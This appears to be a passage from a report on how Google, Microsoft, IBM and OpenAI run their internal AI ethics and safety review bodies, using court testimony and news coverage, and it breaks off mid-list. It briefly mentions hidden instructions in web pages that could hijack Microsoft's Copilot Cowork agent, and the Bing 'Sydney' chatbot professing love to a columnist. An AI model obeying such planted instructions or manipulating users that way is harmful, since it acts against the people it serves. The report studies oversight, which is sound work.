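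Google split up the central team, which had about 30 people, in January 2024, when Gennai left her post as its leader. Dave reported that about 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety department, which fights abuse of Google's services, and that some had not heard how the reviews would continue. Google said the change would strengthen the work by bringing it closer to product reviews. In April 2024 the company also moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, the unit formed when DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory in 2023. Google's *Building for our AI future* explains that the move was meant to bring the teams closer to where the models are built.

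### DeepMind's boards and councils

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Five years later, the day after Google announced ATEAC, Forbes reported that the DeepMind board was still "shrouded in mystery" (reposted in Currier, 2019, *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*). Google had named all eight members of ATEAC, and protests over two of them followed within a week. Because it was secretive, the DeepMind board avoided similar protests, but the public couldn't judge whether it was independent or did anything.

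Later bodies at DeepMind have been internal. By the end of 2023, its Responsibility and Safety Council was handling ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models, including Gemini, the successor to LaMDA. Dave found this in a technical paper on Gemini and noted that the Responsible Innovation team no longer did this work. DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, which deals with the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

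DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A recent version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs or behaviour in conversation. The framework itself does not identify who makes the release decision.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases". Products built on those models go through separate reviews, so a new version of Gemini and a shopping assistant that uses it would have to pass different reviewers. The description of the forum doesn't include its members, meeting schedule or voting rule, or explain how it relates to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The forum may have replaced the council as the decision-maker, or the two may handle different steps.

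The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior management and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council offers "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks, so it is closer to an advisory panel of insiders than to a board committee. The Launch Review forum has the power to approve a model.

Google discloses more about its tests than about its reviewers. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report on how the model compared with the framework's thresholds and why the company judged it safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. This helps outsiders check Google's reasoning about risk. It is less useful for measuring whether Google responds to its reviewers' objections, because a launch report covers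 only a model that was approved. If the forum had sent a model back for two months of further work, the public might see only a later release date.

### The removal of the weapons pledge

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The others were technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google removed the list in February 2025.

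In the foreword to Google's 2026 report, Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, wrote that the company had updated the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI. She did not name any body that had reviewed the change. The ATRC would have been an obvious choice, since its job in 2021 was to set policies across product areas, but she did not say whether Google consulted it or whether anyone there objected.

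The removal also affected the reviewers' work, because the list had given them fixed grounds for rejecting projects. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing a way to apply the surveillance pledge by considering the use, then the user, then the possible safeguards. Reviewers who doubted a military or surveillance project could once argue that Google had publicly ruled it out. Now they have to argue that the harms outweigh the benefits, which executives who want the contract can more easily dispute.

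## Microsoft and IBM: committees that review individual uses

Microsoft and IBM, like Google Cloud, have internal committees that review proposed uses of AI one at a time. At both companies, an employee can start a review, such as a salesperson whose customer wants something unusual, and the hardest cases can reach senior executives. Microsoft publishes the number of cases it receives but little about the outcomes. IBM told reporters about one refusal, but its five-year report on its board doesn't give the number of cases.

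### Microsoft's committees

Microsoft founded the Aether Committee in 2017. Its researchers, engineers and policy experts advise the company on new developments in AI and on its AI principles, which Microsoft adopted in 2018. In 2019 the company added the Office of Responsible AI, which coordinates its responsible AI programme and helped write the Responsible AI Standard, its internal requirements for teams that build AI systems. Microsoft gave this history in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023).

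The more senior Responsible AI Council meets quarterly, led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Aether and the council are both management committees, but the board of directors' Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee also receives regular updates on the programme's progress. The council can hardly decide individual cases, because more than a hundred sensitive ones now arrive between meetings.

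Those cases go through the sensitive-uses review, which the Office of Responsible AI runs. Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include systems that decide who gets healthcare first and cameras in public places that could limit people's right to assemble. The Office also keeps a list of restricted uses that carry set limits, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company's entry in an international reporting scheme. Some of OpenAI's models went to a separate board that the two companies ran jointly.

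### From an employee's referral to a decision

Microsoft's undated training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one request through the system. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee entered all three uses in a central submission tool, which passed them to the local Responsible AI Champ. Champs are employees trained to advise colleagues on the rules and to deal with the Office.

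The champ gathered the facts with the Office, the sales team and the customer. At this stage reviewers also look for earlier rulings on similar uses, and a clear precedent can settle a case. The reviewers decided that all three uses needed more expertise, so they sent them to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. The working group could have passed them to the full Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft's senior leadership team. That team makes the final decision on new kinds of cases with a large impact.

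The working group ruled on each use separately. It would not support face recognition at traffic stops because the technology was too immature to prevent serious harm from mistakes. A wrong match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the module cites research showing that AI misidentifies women and minorities more often. The group allowed a trial inside the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff, exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

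This case includes both a refusal and a conditional approval, with reasons for each. It would make a good entry in an objection record if it had a date and named the customer. A refusal like this can also be left out of the statistics. After Microsoft explained its concerns about the traffic stops, the agency "decided not to pursue that scenario", which a clerk could reasonably record as the customer changing its mind.

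More recent documents describe a Sensitive Uses Panel in place of the working group, and it seems to do much the same job. Its members come from research, policy and engineering, with expertise in fields such as human rights, privacy and security, and they help with the most difficult cases. It is less clear how binding their conclusions are. The module mentions that reviewers at times "advised" teams not to proceed, whereas the company's later reports describe reviews that end in requirements. A product team may well treat advice and requirements alike if it expects senior leadership to back the reviewers.

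### Case counts since 2019

Microsoft has published three annual reports on its programme: the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The first gives the number of sensitive-uses submissions for calendar year 2023, the second gives percentages for 2024 without a total, and the third covers July 2025 to June 2026. The first and third also give running totals since 2019, of over 900 and over 1,900, so readers can estimate the number of submissions in the missing periods by subtraction.

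| Period | Sensitive-uses submissions | Average per month | Reviews of generative AI products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2022 | About 600 (by subtraction) | 12 or 13 | Not stated |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 | Not stated |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550 (by subtraction) | About 31 | More than 1,300 in 2024 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | About 38 | Nearly 2,500 |

The estimates could be off by a few dozen because they assume that the first running total stopped at the end of 2023 and because Microsoft rounds its figures. Even so, submissions have clearly grown, to roughly three times their average rate before 2023, and the growth continued through the period for which Microsoft gave no total.

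Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of submissions in 2023 and 77% in 2024. By the latest year, more than 30% involved agents or similar systems that can carry out tasks on their own. Nearly 30%, or about 135 cases, were systems built for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21% (about 28 cases) were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% (about 13) were in financial services.

The last column of the table counts reviews under a different and much broader process, which generative AI products go through before release. Microsoft partly automates these reviews, which number nearly 2,500 a year, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and a tool sends them the requirements that apply. A product can presumably go through both processes, so adding the two columns could count some products twice.

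The three reports' accounts of these reviews omit how many uses Microsoft refused, how many it approved with conditions, and how many reached the panel or senior leadership. They also omit how long reviews took and whether executives ever overrode the reviewers. The number of full sensitive-uses reviews is uncertain too. When the makers of Copilot for Security, an AI assistant for security analysts, submitted their product, the sensitive-uses team first had to confirm that it met the criteria. Some submissions probably don't meet them and go no further.

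The reports describe several sensitive-uses reviews at length, but all of them ended in a release. The most informative is the review of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that a draft might include findings the radiologist had never made. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until the radiologist signed them off. Microsoft explicitly links both measures to the requirements, so the review probably changed the product.

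The link between review and product changes is weaker for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, which Microsoft released to all its business customers in June 2026. The sensitive-uses team helped identify the risks, such as hidden instructions in a web page that could hijack the agent. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given it, and it refuses to assess the performance of individual employees. But the product team might have planned both limits before the review began, and the report doesn't describe an earlier version to compare.

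### Limits on synthetic voice and other tools

Microsoft's best-known restriction concerns Custom Neural Voice, software that can copy a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who have lost it, but it could also be used to fake a politician's statements. According to Reuters, the Sensitive Uses panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith before agreeing to a full release in February 2021. Microsoft had to verify the consent of anyone whose voice a customer wanted to copy, and a team that included trained champs had to approve each purchase.

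The panel imposed both a delay and conditions. Microsoft had already developed the software when the debate began, so the panel probably held back sales. The length of that delay is harder to determine because engineers may have kept improving the product in the meantime and some customers may have had it before the full release.

In 2025 Custom Neural Voice was still available only to approved customers, who could not use it to impersonate political figures in a misleading way. Microsoft applies similar controls to face recognition, for which government agencies must meet strict criteria, and to the setting that gives customers full control over the content filters on OpenAI's models. Microsoft may later require customers to reconfirm that the information they gave is accurate.

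Voice copying came up as a risk again in 2024, when Microsoft added speech to its Copilot assistant. Users choose from a fixed set of voices, and reviewers and product staff tested whether the system could be made to mimic someone else. The product team then added a check that blocks any speech that sounds too different from those voices.

Some of Microsoft's restrictions clearly came from a law rather than a review body. The EU's AI Act banned certain practices from February 2025, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour. Microsoft added restricted uses to its internal policies to match, and expressly banned social scoring in its customers' code of conduct. Microsoft also said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some specific AI applications, as reported in Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of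 its biometric tech*, but almost nothing is known about these refusals.

### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. This was a much bigger decision than limiting a voice tool, and the dates can show whether Microsoft's own reviews or outside reporting came first.

The Associated Press had reported earlier that year on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. In May, Microsoft said it had reviewed its records. It acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military to help find hostages, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Al Jazeera's *Why has Microsoft cut Israel off from some of its services?*.

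On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Israel's military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would formally review the allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said its standard terms of service prohibit such use. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. GeekWire identified the unit as Unit 8200, a military spy agency, and reported that Microsoft had found evidence supporting the *Guardian* article.

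Outside reporting clearly prompted the action. Microsoft named the article as the reason for its review, and an earlier look at its own records had not led to a cut-off. The second review mattered too, because it gave Microsoft its own evidence to act on. Protesters had been demanding that Microsoft end all its work with the Israeli military, and Smith acknowledged in his message that many employees cared about the issue. This pressure may have made the company act faster, but the article explains the timing better.

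Microsoft disabled only certain services to one unit, far less than the protesters wanted. SC Media reported that the outside review was still under way at the time, and that Israel's defence ministry had relied on Azure to translate communications and support AI systems connected with air strikes.

It isn't known whether the sensitive-uses team ever examined the Israeli contracts. Mass surveillance of civilians would easily meet its human rights criterion, but the process depends on an employee recognising and reporting the use. An employee is fairly likely to do so when a police force asks for face recognition, but much less likely when an existing customer rents more storage, because storage is an ordinary product and the seller may not know what the customer keeps there. A review before the sale could also have approved a harmless use that the customer later changed.

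The sensitive-uses process might therefore work well for new AI products but still miss the most serious uses of Microsoft's technology. Better channels for employees to report concerns could help. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy, partly to cover concerns about AI, although its 2026 report doesn't connect this change with the Israeli case.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM's board is also a management committee, and its route from referral to decision is similar to Microsoft's. *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board* (IBM, November 2024) describes it. The co-chairs were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, the company's global leader for AI ethics. Each business unit has representatives called AI Ethics Focal Points, the first people to contact about a doubtful project.

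A focal point assesses the proposed use by asking what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. For many projects, the focal point can deal with the risks directly, for example by limiting the use. Others go to the board for further review. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board. The report doesn't explain when a case would go to that committee, or whether a business unit that disliked a ruling could appeal to it.

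The board had about 20 members in 2021, all department heads. The members quoted in the 2024 report include the chief sustainability officer, a senior researcher and the general manager in charge of products for IBM's data and AI software. A product manager can tell the board what a restriction would cost and how to build it, but she also has to sell the software the board might restrict. No outsider on the board has the opposite interest.

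IBM's five-year report gives no meeting schedule or case count, and it describes no refusals, so it doesn't show whether the board ever stopped a project. Most of the achievements it lists are publications and training. One useful example is a paper on the risks of large AI models, which became the basis for the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 risks that IBM built into its software for managing AI.

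According to Reuters, a client asked IBM early in the COVID-19 pandemic to adapt its face recognition technology to spot people with fevers and check whether they were wearing face coverings. IBM's board declined. Montgomery said manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

Microsoft's working group refused the traffic stops because the technology made too many mistakes, an objection that would weaken as accuracy improved. IBM's board instead thought the client didn't need the technology at all, an objection that would apply even to a perfect system. Six months after the refusal, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face recognition service. The board may have influenced that decision, or the company may already have been losing interest in the business and given up little by turning down the client.

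The only other subject the same article says the board considered is devices that connect computers to the brain. Members had begun to discuss how IBM should police them, given the fear that hackers might manipulate people's thoughts. The board has since become the Responsible Technology Board, according to an undated IBM article that discusses changes in AI and its regulation over the board's first five years but doesn't add any cases. IBM's one well-documented refusal is therefore more than six years old and predates the spread of generative AI.

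### Comparing counts with anecdotes

Microsoft's figures show that employees use the sensitive-uses process more every year, and that the reviewers now see many agents and healthcare systems. If submissions suddenly fell while the company was releasing more AI products, the figures would also show that the process had collapsed. But they can't show how much power the reviewers have, because the reviewers could have refused none of the 450 submissions or a hundred of them.

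IBM's fever-detection case shows that its board has refused something at least once, and on what grounds. Microsoft's totals, even taken together, do not show this about its own committee. But a single case can't show how often a board refuses projects. IBM, like Google, chose which case to make public, and its board could have approved hundreds of questionable projects in the same year.

This evidence isn't enough to calculate a refusal rate for either company. For IBM, it includes a refusal but no total to compare it with. For Microsoft, it includes totals, but the clearest refusal is undated and covers only one part of a request, and there is no count of the other applications the company declined to build.

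A refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because effective refusals may discourage similar requests. Once salespeople know that Microsoft won't support face recognition at traffic stops, they have little reason to propose it again, and a champ can settle any new request by pointing to the earlier ruling. The rate would then fall even though the committee's influence had grown. A rising rate could mean that reviewers had become stricter or that sales staff had started proposing worse projects.

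Annual figures for each outcome would be more informative, especially if they separated refusals from cases where the customer withdrew after hearing the reviewers' concerns. Microsoft could probably produce them without much trouble. In 2024 it introduced an internal tool that puts its responsible AI requirements in one workflow, and that September it added a dashboard to track whether teams had completed those requirements.

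## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft's sensitive-uses process can only catch a risky use if somebody reports it. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI, had much the same weakness. It was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft released one publicly without the board's approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since faced accusations that he twice misled colleagues about the board's reviews.

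Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in California in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI argued that he mainly wanted to undermine a rival. The other main source is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. It drew on internal memos that they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Unlike journalists' sources, the trial witnesses spoke under oath, but even an honest witness may be repeating something learned second-hand.

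### What the board was for

OpenAI trains its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft puts the models in its own products, so either company could be the first to release a new one. In a paper dated 26 October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to, and had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as a search engine.

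For each review, staff recorded in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These records could include results from outside evaluators and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of any product it built on the model. By October 2023 the DSB had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

The board's membership, thresholds, voting rule and meeting dates do not appear to be public. It was probably a management committee shared by the two companies. OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July 2024 that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", so on paper it could withhold approval. Eight days later, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman what the threshold was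 and how the board reached its decisions.

Some insiders were unimpressed by the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, thought the company's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely slowed anything down. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, was a little more positive in her deposition for the trial. In live coverage, Lopatto (2026) reported her view that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner also said there was no clear way to test a model for safety, so even a diligent board would have had to rely heavily on judgment.

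### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it and before OpenAI had released the model anywhere. Microsoft eventually admitted this, and the remaining disputes are about who knew and what they did about it.

The first public signs came in February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be accurate about 2020, but it doesn't establish which model people in India were using two years later.

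Kokotajlo made the specific accusation in June 2024, in a *New York Times* story carried by the NZ Herald. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the Bing version in India contained GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft didn't have the DSB's approval. According to him, the board found out from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider release. If he is right, Microsoft failed and so did the board, because the board could still have objected once it knew.

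Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article. Microsoft later reversed its denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates the reversal to after the *New Yorker* investigation, but it must have come much earlier, since Warren and Trahan cited "Microsoft's admission" in August 2024.

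In Madhyamam's summary of Farrow and Marantz's investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported something similar in 2023. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, although that warning may have been about the main Bing launch rather than the Indian test.

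It is less clear what Altman knew. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. If he knew, he kept a serious breach from the board responsible for supervising him. But the same summary says that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, in which case he may have had nothing to report. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but didn't make clear which ones.

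Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified at the trial in May 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that she said the Indian deployment went ahead before the DSB's review, but that she didn't think the model posed a huge risk. Under cross-examination, she also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These concessions make her more credible because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness.

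Her view of the risk doesn't excuse the missing review. Microsoft was supposed to establish that GPT-4 was safe enough before the public used it, and a company that skips this step with a fairly harmless model could skip it with a dangerous one. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in *The New Yorker*, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### The three GPT-4 features

Altman made his first disputed statement about the DSB in the winter of 2022, when he told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described this in a book excerpt published in 2025, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises.

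Farrow and Marantz of the *New Yorker* reported much the same thing. They added that Toner asked for documentation and found that the most controversial features "had not, in fact" received approval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Hagey and the *New Yorker* reporters may have relied on the same people or papers, so the two accounts support each other less than they might seem to.

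Neither account explains what happened to the other two features. The DSB may have rejected them, still been considering them, or never received them. Altman might have misunderstood the DSB's decision or expected the remaining approvals soon. Even so, he reportedly told the directors that a safety check was complete when most of it wasn't.

Toner's sworn testimony supports her broader complaint about Altman. She said directors were routinely left uninformed and had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Their testimony makes the story about the features more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence of what Altman said about them.

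Altman doesn't seem to have answered the claim directly. When Toner criticised his honesty publicly in 2024, OpenAI did not respond to Fortune (2024). In a blog post of 11 April 2026, described by AI Directory (2026), he admitted to mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with the directors. When he testified at the trial in May, he gave general answers about his trustworthiness.

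Toner could check Altman's statement only because the DSB's decisions were documented and she asked to see them. If the directors had continued to rely on Altman's summary, they would have believed that the DSB had approved all three features. Schuett and colleagues recommended several sources of information for ethics boards, and the same advice would have helped the directors who were supposed to supervise the DSB.

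### Murati and the legal department

The other statement concerned a new model in 2023, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports the video deposition of Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. The court played it on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said he was not. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue, and his account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure that the board reviewed the model.

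This is stronger evidence than the story about the features because Murati was under oath and had heard both men herself. She could still have been wrong about Altman's intentions, since he might have misunderstood Kwon or treated a tentative legal opinion as final. She also now runs a competing AI company. But she also described a wider problem with Altman, which Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quoted as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

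In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. It adds almost nothing to Murati's testimony except evidence that she was already making the same complaint that year, long before the lawsuit. One section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that every screenshot in that section came from Murati. He said he had never asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had learned no new facts that contradicted Murati, but he had come to appreciate "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

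Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo's claim was true, and a lawyer's contention is not evidence. Murati's sworn account is better evidence, so the DSB probably did review the model.

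### The firing of Altman

OpenAI's directors voted to fire Altman on 16 November 2023. According to TechCrunch, the Indian deployment was one of the warning signs that led to the vote. The firing was at most partly a response to the bypassed review, because the directors also had grievances unrelated to the DSB. For example, they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Toner said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety.

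The directors reinstated Altman within days because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Campbell, who was still at the company, worried that their replacements had less experience with safety. OpenAI later gave a committee of its directors responsibility for safety, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial.

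### Counting the reviews that should have happened

As far as anyone outside the two companies can tell, the DSB recorded no objections to the India test. The test bypassed the board's review, so members who might have objected never got the chance. The record would look the same if the board had examined GPT-4 in time and found no problems.

GPT-4 Turbo could easily have been another such case. If Murati had taken Altman at his word, the company would have released the model without a review, and the DSB would have had no reason to record anything. A useful record therefore has to start with the releases that required review, whether or not the review took place. For these releases, it would look roughly like this:

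| Release | Approved or reviewed beforehand? | Known objection by the DSB | Status of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | No | None | Admitted by Microsoft after a denial; supported by Campbell's sworn testimony |
| Three GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Only one approved | None, though the board may have rejected the other two | Reported by journalists; no direct reply from Altman known |
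| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Probably reviewed | None | Murati's sworn testimony; Musk's lawyer contended that no review took place |

The second column shows whether each release got the review it needed. There were no objections in any of the three cases, so readers who looked only at objections might think the board was satisfied each time.

Such a list also needs a clear rule about what counts as a release. A company might call a limited trial research, but Microsoft's own wording covered a model's first release and its use in a product, and the India test used GPT-4 with real Bing users. The list should also record each exemption, who granted it and why. Murati had to ask Kwon privately whether the legal department had really exempted the model. A written exemption would have let her, the DSB and the directors check for themselves.

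In their August 2024 letter, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every instance in which one of its products had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked for a flowchart of the review process showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule the veto. They requested answers by 22 August, but neither the list nor the flowchart appears to be public.

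## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

After Altman's return, OpenAI put a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, in charge of safety. The committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for two delays. Such evidence about a frontier developer's review body is rare, but the models, dates and reasons are not public.

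### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI's directors formed the committee on 28 May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had recently quit over the company's priorities. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying the disagreement had "reached a breaking point".

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who also chaired the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of preparedness, security and safety systems. So Altman and his staff were helping to review work they were responsible for.

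OpenAI changed the committee on 16 September 2024, when it published the results of the review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left the committee, and OpenAI listed only directors as members. Company leaders would brief the members on safety tests for major releases, and the members could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

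It wasn't quite clear whether the committee could delay a launch alone. The September announcement gave it oversight of launches "along with the full board". In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay as the committee's own. Two months later, a new version of the Preparedness Framework gave the board the power to reverse a decision. The difference would matter if the committee wanted a delay that the other directors opposed.

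The September announcement also names one model that the committee had reviewed, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The review took place before the committee became independent, so Altman was probably still a member.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions, according to a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026). The coalition considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

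The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Several of the concessions concern its work:

- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
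- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter's "full observation rights" also give him access to the information the company's board receives about AI safety decisions. This helps only if the information reaches the board. An observer in 2022 would have missed Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, just as the directors did.

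Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The biggest change was probably that OpenAI could no longer take that authority away just by rewriting its own policy. It would now have to break or renegotiate commitments to two states.

The limits of the committee's authority are still uncertain. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, and it hasn't publicly defined "safety and security". The term might cover only catastrophic risks from new models, or it might also cover OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

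Enforcement is another weak point. If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. But when the coalition wrote its report, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have been voting on their own dismissal. By the coalition's count, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

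| From | Directors on the committee | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman; Nakasone from June | Recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Delay, shared with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter (chair), Nakasone and two other directors | Require safeguards or halt the release |
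| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

### How a model goes through review

The committee is the last step in a process that OpenAI set out in its Preparedness Framework. The latest known version is from April 2025, though OpenAI has said it will change the framework. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it creates a new kind of danger.

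Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a beginner make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. The review would go like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.
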